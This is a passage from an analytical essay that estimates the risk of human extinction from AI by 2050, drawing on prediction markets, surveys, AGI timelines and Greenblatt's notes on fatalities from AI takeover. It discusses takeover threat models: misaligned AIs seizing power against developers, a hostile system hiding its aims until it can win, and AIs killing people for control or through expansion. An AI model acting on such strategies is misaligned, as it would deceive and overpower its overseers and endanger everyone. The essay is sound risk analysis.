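He thought the true figure was higher because the steps are correlated. If AGI arrives early, superintelligence will probably follow quickly. Raising the second step from 48% to 70% to account for this gives 5.3%.

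The third and fourth steps in the chain don't fit together exactly, as jack admitted. Metaculus counted a transition as good if "widely held moral ideals" guided the future. A permanent dictatorship would fail that test even if it killed no one, but the 75% applies only to AI catastrophes that have already killed at least a tenth of humanity. If a third of bad transitions killed that many people, the result would fall from 3.6% to 1.2%.

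Another user on the thread asked for a plausible way that everyone could die. He doubted that even a nuclear winter would do it, and did not see how an AI would. He put the chance of a catastrophe at a low single-digit percentage and the chance of extinction about ten times lower. He was willing to worry more about superintelligence "in a few decades", but not in the seven years then left before the 2030 deadline, so he could still have been quite worried about 2050.

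Readers who discussed the 2022 tournament online had the same argument at greater length. One, whose job had involved supply chains, thought that those of an AI at war with humanity would be very easy to sabotage, and that an AI that released a plague would also have to stop people from closing borders or finding a treatment. The reader added that humans have often tried to exterminate other humans, and that these attempts are so well documented because some people survived them.

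Pessimists in that discussion replied that few people in 1938 would have given much chance to the murder of six million Jews within a few years, and that few physicists in 1935 expected an atomic bomb within ten years. These examples show that disasters can happen even when informed people dismiss them. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the people who chose them already knew the outcomes, and nobody keeps a comparable list of unprecedented disasters that never came.

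Scrooge McDuck, a LessWrong user who runs markets on Manifold, takes a third position in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a series of short posts. In plagues, wars and financial crises, small disasters are common and larger ones progressively rarer. Scrooge McDuck expects deaths from AI to follow roughly the same pattern, and doubts that pessimists know enough to predict a jump from a few accidents to eight billion simultaneous deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect a hostile system to behave well until it is strong enough to win, which would remove the mid-sized disasters. That strategy requires aims and patience, which plagues and earthquakes lack, so their death tolls are weak evidence about whether AI would cause mid-sized disasters first.

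People who trade on AI extinction mostly don't picture it as sudden. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov reports the leading answers in his Manifold market on how AI would kill everyone, if it did. The favourite was AI gradually crowding humans out by taking over the world's resources, and an engineered pandemic came second.

### Audiences who chose to attend

The Harvard event of March 2026 gives a rough measure of self-selection. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after Soares spoke. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was in the 40–60% band.

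Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The question used the same wording as earlier surveys.

| Who answered | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% |

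If public views had not changed since 2023, people who agreed would have to be 5.7 times as likely to attend and answer as people who disagreed. If the audience were drawn from people with the undergraduates' views, the factor would be about 20. Some of this gap must be due to views changing over time, as AI improved a great deal between the surveys. The audience was also mostly older than the students and from outside the university, with only four undergraduates among the 89. Still, an evening lecture seems able to produce a selection effect as large as the one required in the invented example of commenters.

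Before the talk, people who had heard little about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who had heard a great deal, so the audience's pessimism did not come from knowing the arguments. The event changed the newcomers' estimates most. It consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin put objections to Soares, and questions from the audience.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
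|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median for the whole group rose to the 60–80% band. The fall among the experts comes from only two people, so it is weak evidence. The poll was anonymous, but some newcomers may still have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker who hoped they would. Nobody surveyed them again, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. If the effect is real, a website that keeps attracting newcomers to these arguments will keep having users whose estimates have just gone up.

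Reader polls are self-selected, as lecture audiences are, although their results aren't always extreme. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) cites a poll by the science news site Live Science in which 46% of readers wanted AI development halted because of existential risks. That is close to the 48% of American adults who chose a pause in Politico's poll of September 2026, and well above the 30% who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate them. The questions differ too much to show whether the readers were gloomier than the public, and there is no standard correction for a self-selected sample.

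### Why market prices on extinction mislead

On most subjects, a prediction market gives people a reason to correct a wrong price, because they can profit by doing so. Manifold had a market in June 2026 on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. It stood at 14%, with 814 traders. Metaculus's closest equivalent was at 2%. These are the possible results for two people who trade at that price, treating 1 mana as a dollar:

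| Trade | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Buy "extinction" for 14 cents | Lose 14 cents | Win a dollar that nobody can collect |
| Buy "survival" for 86 cents | Gain 14 cents | Lose 86 cents that nobody will miss |

Someone who buys "extinction" and holds it can only lose money, whatever the true probability is, because nobody would be left to collect if it happened. That should push the price below the probability traders assign to extinction.

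A different problem can hold the price too high. A buyer of "survival" has to wait for the money. Suppose someone at the end of 2026 buys a share that pays a dollar if humans survive 2050. At a price of 95 cents, the yearly return is

(1 ÷ 0.95)^(1/24) − 1 = 0.2%

Most savings accounts pay more. If the trader could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, the share would be worth buying only below 39 cents. So if worried traders pushed survival down to 40 cents, implying a 60% chance of extinction, even someone certain that humans would survive would have no financial reason to correct the price. Traders on Manifold bet mana, which earns no interest, but they could instead use it on questions that pay out next month.

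The two problems bias the price in opposite directions, so a reader can't correct for them by assuming that it is always too low or too high. Scrooge McDuck concludes that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's post calls them "mana-weighted polls", in which people with more play money have more votes.

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found that separate markets for extinction by AI before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. Traders either saw almost no additional risk between 2060 and 2150 or saw no point in working out the difference. In the thread on extinction before 2030, the commenter jack noticed that the price was lower than in a similar market that counted only extinction caused by AI. The two prices can't both be probabilities, because extinction from any cause is at least as likely as extinction from AI.

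Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. This is a good record for elections and sport, but it comes from resolved questions, and nobody would be alive to resolve a question after human extinction. An error of 4 points would also be larger than nearly every extinction forecast on Metaculus.

#### Attempts to repair the bets

Yudkowsky tried to get around the problem with a market on extinction by 2030 that closes in 2027 and refunds everyone's stake. Traders keep any profit from earlier trades, so a pessimist can buy "yes" and sell at a higher price if other people become more frightened. In the LessWrong post, this market stood at 13% and an ordinary one on the same outcome at 5%. The refund removes the penalty for buying "yes", and the market may also attract people who agree with Yudkowsky. But its traders are betting on one another's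 future opinions, so the price can stay at any level if nobody expects those opinions to change.

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* depends on a poll that its creator promises to hold in 2100. In it, philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences will say what probability people should have given to extinction, or something worse, before 2075. One user asked what would happen if the creator was dead by then. The market's 17 traders put the answer at 38%. Everyone polled will know that humanity survived, which may make the danger look smaller to them than it was.

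Scrooge McDuck's own solution is a series of markets on AI disasters of different sizes before 2029. Almost everyone would survive most of these disasters, so winners could collect. But the markets have too few traders. At the time of the LessWrong post, the series gave a 55% chance that AI would kill at least 1,000 people and a 56% chance that it would kill at least 10,000, which can't both be right. Defining the disaster is also hard. A reader asked whether a trillion-dollar fall in technology shares after the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, would count as a trillion dollars of damage.

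Metaculus has no prices, but scoring creates a similar temptation. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* drew a reply quoting a comment from the site's question on extinction by 2100. The commenter advised people to enter the lowest possible probability. If humanity survives they will earn the most points, and if it doesn't, nobody will care. The commenter described this as a "pseudo humorous" remark, but the person who quoted it thought some forecasters took such advice seriously. (The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring to avoid the problem.)

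Another commenter objected that hardly any forecaster will be around to enjoy the points. They guessed a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive and a 15% chance that the user will still care. Multiplied together, these come to about one in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the points. This is a good reply for the 2100 question, but a much weaker one for the question about the five years after AGI, which many of today's forecasters could expect to see settled.

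### The prepaid bet

Someone who bets on human extinction could not collect after winning, but the other bettor can pay him in advance, while he can still use the money. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Let *p* be the chance that AI ends the world by the deadline, and *r* the yearly return above inflation that the $100 could have earned elsewhere over the 13 years. The bet breaks even when

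**200 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × (1 + *r*)¹³**

| Yearly return available elsewhere, above inflation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Caplan should want the bet if he thinks the risk is below the figure in the right-hand column, and Yudkowsky should want it if he thinks the risk is above. The bet is even odds on the end of the world only in the first row, though people often describe it that way. If Caplan could have earned 4% above inflation in the stock market, he needed to think the risk was under 17%.

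The last row shows that the bet could also be an ordinary loan. If the world doesn't end, Yudkowsky has in effect borrowed $100 at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone paying a higher rate on credit card debt could save money by taking the same deal, even if they were certain that humanity would survive. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay. Caplan and Yudkowsky had public reputations to protect and only $200 at stake, but a stranger might not repay $200,000.

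A prepaid bet on survival to 2050 would be an even weaker measure of small risks. At 2% annual interest, $100 lent for 24 years should return $161 if there is no risk of extinction and $179 if the risk is 10%. A pessimist offering $179 would be paying about 0.4 percentage points more in annual interest, and a lender's doubts about being repaid could easily cancel that out.

### Extinction risk and interest rates

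People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. Scrooge McDuck recalls the economist Tyler Cowen doubting the sincerity of AI pessimists because they don't take on large debts. Scrooge McDuck thinks borrowing heavily would be a bad plan even for someone who expects superintelligence soon, because it breaks the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. Few pessimists are certain they will die, and those who borrow heavily and survive will have to repay the loan.

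Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for the same behaviour across whole markets in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) Their argument uses the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In a standard economic model,

**real interest rate ≈ impatience + effect of expected growth + yearly risk of extinction**

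The prospect of rapid growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be richer later want to spend some of that wealth now. The prospect of extinction also raises them, because a loan is worthless to a lender who won't be alive for the repayment. Expecting either an AI that makes everyone rich or one that kills everyone should therefore push up long-term rates. Those rates were low at the start of 2023, and the three economists concluded that investors were not expecting either kind of AI within thirty years.

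This test detects extreme beliefs much better than moderate ones. A 90% risk of extinction by the end of 2050 is about 9% a year if the annual risk is constant. If investors in general agreed with MIRI's leaders, long-term real rates should therefore be roughly nine percentage points higher than otherwise. A 10% risk by the same date would add about 0.4 points, and a 3% risk about 0.1. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can move rates by more than 0.4 points. If rates rose sharply, the rise alone would not show whether investors expected great wealth or extinction.

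Low interest rates are also evidence of what investors believe, but this is useful only if investors have thought about the risk of extinction. Well-informed investors can usually profit from other people's mistakes. But an investor who correctly foresaw extinction could profit by betting on higher rates only if other investors came to share that fear while there was still time to spend the money.

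## How much of the risk falls before 2050

Few published forecasts of extinction stop at 2050. For those that give a later or earlier date, the constant-hazard formula yields a rough figure.

| Forecast | Outcome | Stated risk | Risk by 2050 at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% by 2120 | 3.1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 5% by 2070 | 3.0% |
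| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Existential catastrophe | 25% by 2100 | 9% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10% by 2036 | 22% |

Ord's estimate is twice Carlsmith's but covers twice as many years, so the two imply almost the same risk by 2050. Hinton's estimate runs only to 2036, so it is a minimum for the risk by 2050. It rises to 22% only if the annual risk stays the same until 2050. Hinton's is also the only estimate in the table that covers extinction alone.

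The formula can't convert a forecast that has no deadline, but the 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests how much of the risk researchers expect within a century. One group of respondents gave a mean probability of 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, and a different group gave 14.4% for the next 100 years. If the two groups were alike, researchers place almost nine tenths of the risk within those 100 years. If the yearly risk is constant, 14.4% over a century is about 4.1% by 2050.

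### Forecasts that give both dates

Participants in the 2022 tournament and the 2026 expert panel gave separate answers for 2050 and 2100, so the assumption of a constant hazard can be tested against their answers. Years in the table are counted from the end of 2022 for the tournament and the end of 2026 for the panel.

| Outcome and group | Stated for 2100 | Constant hazard implies for 2050 | Stated for 2050 |
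|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, tournament's AI experts | 3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction, tournament's superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AI catastrophe, tournament's AI experts | 12% | 4.5% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, tournament's superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.77% | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe, 2026 panel, rapid progress | 10% | 3.4% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, 2026 panel, slow progress | 2% | 0.65% | 1% |

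The superforecasters' answers on extinction are the furthest from a constant hazard, which would put 36% of the century's risk before 2050. They put only 8% there. Yet their answers on catastrophe match a constant hazard almost perfectly. Their median for extinction is 4% of their median for catastrophe by 2050, but 18% by 2100, so they seem to have expected early AI disasters to leave survivors and later ones to be deadlier.

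Forecasters who put most of the risk after 2050 may expect powerful AI to arrive late, or may expect the danger to grow slowly after it arrives. Those who put most of it before 2050 may expect powerful AI to arrive early, or may expect a few dangerous years followed by safer ones. Readers can't tell which reason a forecaster has from the probabilities for 2050 and 2100 alone.

The answers for 2030 add some detail. From all three dates, one can work out an average yearly risk for each period.

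| Average yearly risk | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, tournament's AI experts | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction, tournament's superforecasters | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Catastrophe, 2026 panel, rapid progress | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

So the AI experts' exact match for 2050 is partly luck. They saw almost no risk before 2030, the highest risk in the two decades after, and somewhat lower risk later. The superforecasters expected the yearly risk to still be rising after 2050. In the panel's rapid scenario, the yearly risk falls from the start, which makes sense because the scenario assumes that AI rivals the best humans by 2030.

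All of these are medians of separate questions, and a different person may be in the middle for 2050 than for 2100. Suppose one forecaster says 0% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, a second says 1% for both dates, and a third says 5% for both. The medians are 1% and 5%, which would put a fifth of the risk before 2050, even though two of the three forecasters put all of their risk there. People also like round numbers, so the panel's 5% and 10% may not reflect a considered view that exactly half the risk falls before 2050.

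### When powerful AI might arrive

A reader who doesn't want to assume a constant hazard can split the risk in two:

**extinction risk by 2050 = chance that powerful AI arrives by 2050 × chance of extinction by 2050 if it does**

The first factor depends heavily on what counts as powerful AI. Portfolio reports that researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave HLMI, which can do every task, an even chance of existing by 2042. They gave the full automation of labour an even chance only by 2098. AI Impacts defines full automation as the point at which people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

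An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 56-year gap is therefore hard to justify, and the researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why it is so large. The gap matters a great deal here because the HLMI date makes arrival before 2050 more likely than not, while the later one makes it unlikely. The HLMI date has also moved quickly, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

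The expert panel received a more precise definition in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

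Reports that "experts expect AGI in 2050" leave out the condition. Including it gives

0.80 × 50% = 40%

for arrival by 2050, 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. (These products combine medians, so they are approximate.) The superforecasters also said 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

People closer to the industry forecast much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes regular estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

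Metaculus forecasters fall in between. In one 2026 reading of the site's question list, the median date was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI system. Another reading that year showed August 2028 and October 2032, so the dates are uncertain by at least a year or two.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | AI that does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
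| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | Machines that could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Commercial AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work | about 40% by 2050 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 50% by 2030 or 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

#### How much weight the early dates deserve

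The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. That milestone is reached when a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November, both expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

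The main cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. A surprise of this size may mean that AI is moving faster than they thought, but it also shows that their model was poor. They rushed the post out and say it may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

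In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam rejects this approach. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts had predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. But he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, the company METR was describing.

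Past forecasts give some reason not to dismiss the early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what a chief executive expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If his forecast slipped by a similar proportion, AGI would still arrive well before 2040. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. Both men work for a company that sells AI, and errors over 18 months may be a poor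 guide to errors over several years.

All the AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August 2026, when it said its forecasts describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates, even if they fully accept the group's modelling.

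### Multiplying arrival by conditional risk

The next table combines a late and an early view of when AGI will arrive with three levels of extinction risk. The 40% comes from the expert panel, and 90% would suit someone who roughly trusts the Metaculus dates. Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and that its AI experts gave 6%. Because those figures cover the years to 2100, they are probably too high for 2050. The 50% is for someone who thinks extinction is as likely as not.

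| Chance of extinction by 2050 if powerful AI has arrived | 40% chance of arrival by 2050 | 90% chance of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 6% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |

Moving from the late view to the early one a little more than doubles the risk, while moving from the top row to the bottom one multiplies it by 50. Someone who already gives arrival a 40% chance can multiply their risk estimate by at most 2.5 by changing their mind about arrival alone. News that AI is ahead of schedule can greatly change a forecast for 2030, but it can't change one for 2050 nearly as much.

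The tournament's forecasts can be taken apart in the same way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that by 2050 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 46%. Dividing the extinction forecasts by these figures gives:

| Group | Extinction by 2050 | AGI by 2050 | Implied risk if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
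| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 20.5% | 0.15% |
| AI experts | 1.1% | 46% | 2.4% |

The two extinction forecasts differ 37-fold. Different views on when AGI will arrive account for a factor of 2.2, and different views on what happens afterwards account for a factor of about 16. These factors are very rough because only five AI experts answered the AGI question, but the second would have to be badly wrong for arrival to be the larger part of the disagreement. Superforecasters have come to expect AI sooner since 2022. If they now gave AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and kept the same implied risk of extinction if it arrives, their extinction forecast would rise only from 0.03% to about 0.06%.

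The two factors are linked, however. An early arrival leaves more years before 2050 in which something can go wrong. It also leaves less time to prepare, as members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel argued. Someone who moves their arrival date from 2045 to 2028 should probably raise the second factor as well.

Multiplying also leaves out anything AI does before it reaches the chosen milestone. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone had observed HLMI. This is a fair objection, because a system could be excellent at hacking and biology before it could do plumbing well. The risk of extinction depends on when AI becomes able to overpower or kill people, and nobody in these surveys gave a date for that. The superhuman researcher comes closer to that milestone than HLMI does, because a company could use one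 to build much stronger systems quickly.

### The Metaculus date for an AI extinction

Metaculus users estimated when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe wiped out humanity before 2300. In November 2025, the median was July 2046, and the middle half of the distribution ran from July 2033 to 2084. The median had been February 2046 in an October reading of Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022).

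The 2046 median applies only to the cases where AI does kill everyone. In those cases, these forecasters think extinction is slightly more likely than not to happen by the end of 2050. A straight line between the median and the upper quartile puts the chance at about 53%. Between 75% and 100% of the cases fall by 2100, so 53–71% of this century's risk comes before the end of 2050. The same site's users put the chance of AI reducing the population below 5,000 by 2100 at only 2%. Applying the 53–71% share to that forecast gives a risk of 1.1–1.4% by the end of 2050, compared with about 0.7% if the risk were the same every year.

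The Metaculus users therefore expected more of the risk to come early than the tournament's participants did. Most of the users probably expected AGI much sooner, which would explain the difference even if both groups thought it equally dangerous. But there were only 71 Metaculus users. Their forecast date for a lesser AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, was ten years earlier, in April 2036.

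### Whether the risk peaks early or builds up slowly

Someone who thinks AI will arrive by 2030 still has to estimate how much of the risk comes in the following 20 years. A total risk of 10%, for example, might all fall in the five years after arrival or be spread evenly over a century.

| Arrival at the end of | Extinction by 2050 if the risk lasts five years | Extinction by 2050 if it is spread over a century |
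|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2060 | 0% | 0% |

If the risk peaks soon after AI arrives, the risk before 2050 is the same whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2045. A ten-year delay would then reduce that risk only if people used the time to make AI safer, or if the delay pushed arrival past the mid-2040s. If the risk builds up slowly, each year of delay removes a year of exposure before 2050.

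The main argument for an early peak in risk is that AI could soon improve itself. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that people would be in an extremely bad position if a misaligned one built its successors. On this view, the outcome depends on a short period in which AI systems become more capable than their overseers. If people survived that period with AI they could trust, that AI could help them guard against later dangers, so the yearly risk should fall sharply.

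The AI experts in the tournament seem to have thought the risk was highest in the decades after AGI arrives. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and 7% by 2200. If AGI arrived in 2060, that would be a yearly risk of about 0.15% until 2100 and 0.01% in the following century. The superforecasters answered 1% and 3%, which is close to a constant yearly risk. But only 23 experts answered, and when the question instead assumed "transformative AI", meaning a year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak, they answered 3% and 5%, which puts less of the risk before 2100. The questions also covered extinction from any cause, not just AI.

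The risk could build up more slowly for several reasons. Companies will keep releasing new systems, and a later one could be dangerous even if the earlier ones were safe. Institutions may hand over control to AI gradually, and a hostile system might wait years before acting. AI may also improve less suddenly than the early-peak argument requires. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model to account for the training that developers must run before they can use a software improvement, which made very fast take-offs less likely in the model.

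The panel's rapid scenario is better evidence on this point than the tournament, because powerful AI arrives by 2030 in that scenario. The median expert still put half of the century's risk of catastrophe after 2050, so the yearly risk only halves. Some of those later catastrophes would come from people misusing AI, which could continue for as long as AI exists, so the risk of extinction from AI acting alone might fall faster.

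An early loss of control would not necessarily mean an early extinction, either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi distinguishes four intervals: the time until AI reaches a given ability, until people can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Lifland's most alarming statement in November was that he was "very worried" that humanity might not be in control of its future within 3–12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean something milder, such as gradual disempowerment. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also warned of a possible AI takeover within 6–12 months.

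An early peak is therefore more plausible for the risk of takeover than for the risk of extinction. If AI could improve itself within a few years, who controls the world might be settled well before 2050. The deaths could follow within months, as MIRI expects, or much later. For someone who expects powerful AI by the early 2030s, assuming a constant hazard to 2100 probably puts too little of the extinction risk before 2050. A reasonable guess is that half the risk or somewhat more falls before then, in line with the Metaculus date. Even a third is probably too much for someone who expects powerful AI after 2045.

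## Whether losing control of AI would kill everyone

Someone who expects AI systems to seize power by 2035 can still expect humans to be alive in 2050, though not in charge. The AIs might need people to run power stations and repair machines. They might care about people slightly, or consider them too weak to be worth killing. They might also kill everyone, but only after 2050.

### Greenblatt's estimate

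In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive will die, averaged over the possible outcomes. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. Power that AIs gain through deals with humans doesn't count if the AIs largely keep those deals. He defines extinction as a takeover that leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone else without their consent, but not if they agree to become digital copies, so a world with no biological humans might not count as extinct.

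He considers three ways a takeover could kill people:

| Cause | Chance that it ends humanity | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run industry spreads until people can't live on Earth | 15% | about 30% of people die in expectation |
| AIs kill people to win power or keep it | 5% | about 25% of people die in expectation |
| AIs want people dead or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

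The second row assumes that industry hasn't already ended humanity. The extinction figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway, so the total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half

Greenblatt agrees with MIRI that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very weak motive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

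He puts the chance that the AI has at least a weak motive to spare people at 85%. Training might leave it with some concern for them, or others might reward it for sparing them. Those others could include aliens it meets later and partners in "acausal trade", where parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. He gives a 20% chance that a weak motive fails, because the AI might be unwilling to accept any delay, be racing other AIs, or never act on such a low priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68% chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs might care much more about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

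An AI with only a weak motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Such a motive would also do little to stop an AI from killing people to gain control. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are only just strong enough to take over, because they would have more to fear from human resistance. But they might also spare people for a while to keep human allies.

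One reader accepted most of this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader thinks developers skilled enough to make an AI care about actual humans would also have prevented the takeover, and that partial success would more likely produce an AI that runs simulations of people praising it. If an AI with no motive to spare people would kill everyone, as Greenblatt believes, the reader's figure makes extinction after a takeover at least 85% likely. Nearly all of the gap between 25% and 85% comes from a guess about the motives of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

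### What the estimate implies for 2050

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, their numbers give

0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75%

for a takeover that leads to extinction, a quarter of the figure for takeover alone. They also imply that 17.5% of people now alive would die in expectation, or about 1.5 billion.

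The 8.75% is not a forecast for the next ten years. Shlegeris's figure covers takeovers up to 2036, and Greenblatt gives each of them another 300 years to kill everyone. The share that falls before 2050 depends on how the danger changes after the takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the takeover as time zero and writes the chance that humanity survives for *t* years afterwards as

**M(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)**

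where *m*(*s*) is the hazard rate *s* years after the takeover. Greenblatt's estimate fixes only one point on this curve, since M(300) = 0.75. The next table assumes that any takeover happens at the end of 2030, which leaves 20 years to the end of 2050.

| How the 25% is spread over the 300 years | Extinction by 2050, given takeover | With a 35% chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first 20 years | 25% | 8.8% |
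| Half in the first 20 years | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| The same yearly risk throughout | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Most of the causes Greenblatt lists would act early. Killing for power would happen during or soon after the takeover, and factories that build more factories would cover the planet in less than three centuries. His reasoning therefore best fits something between the first two rows. If AIs depended on human workers for a decade or more, the figure would be lower.

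### Reasons an AI might remove humans

Soares expects a takeover to kill everyone, both because people could still threaten the AI and because its other plans would kill them as a side effect. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he describes the first reason as not leaving "clever antagonists" behind. That reason is strongest while the AI is still fighting for control, because once it controls every chip factory and data centre, it can prevent rivals without killing anyone.

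The second reason applies after the struggle is over. Greenblatt accepts it for AIs that don't care about people at all, so he and Soares disagree mainly about how many AIs would be like that. A commenter on Soares's essay took a position close to Greenblatt's, writing that a takeover killing billions is "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

Pessimists commonly argue that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning and finds 14 chains, from 12 speakers, with this outcome. One step in them is that most possible goals have no place for humans. That alone doesn't mean an AI would get rid of people, since most human goals have no place for beetles and people haven't wiped them out. The argument also requires that AI and humans compete for land, energy or materials.

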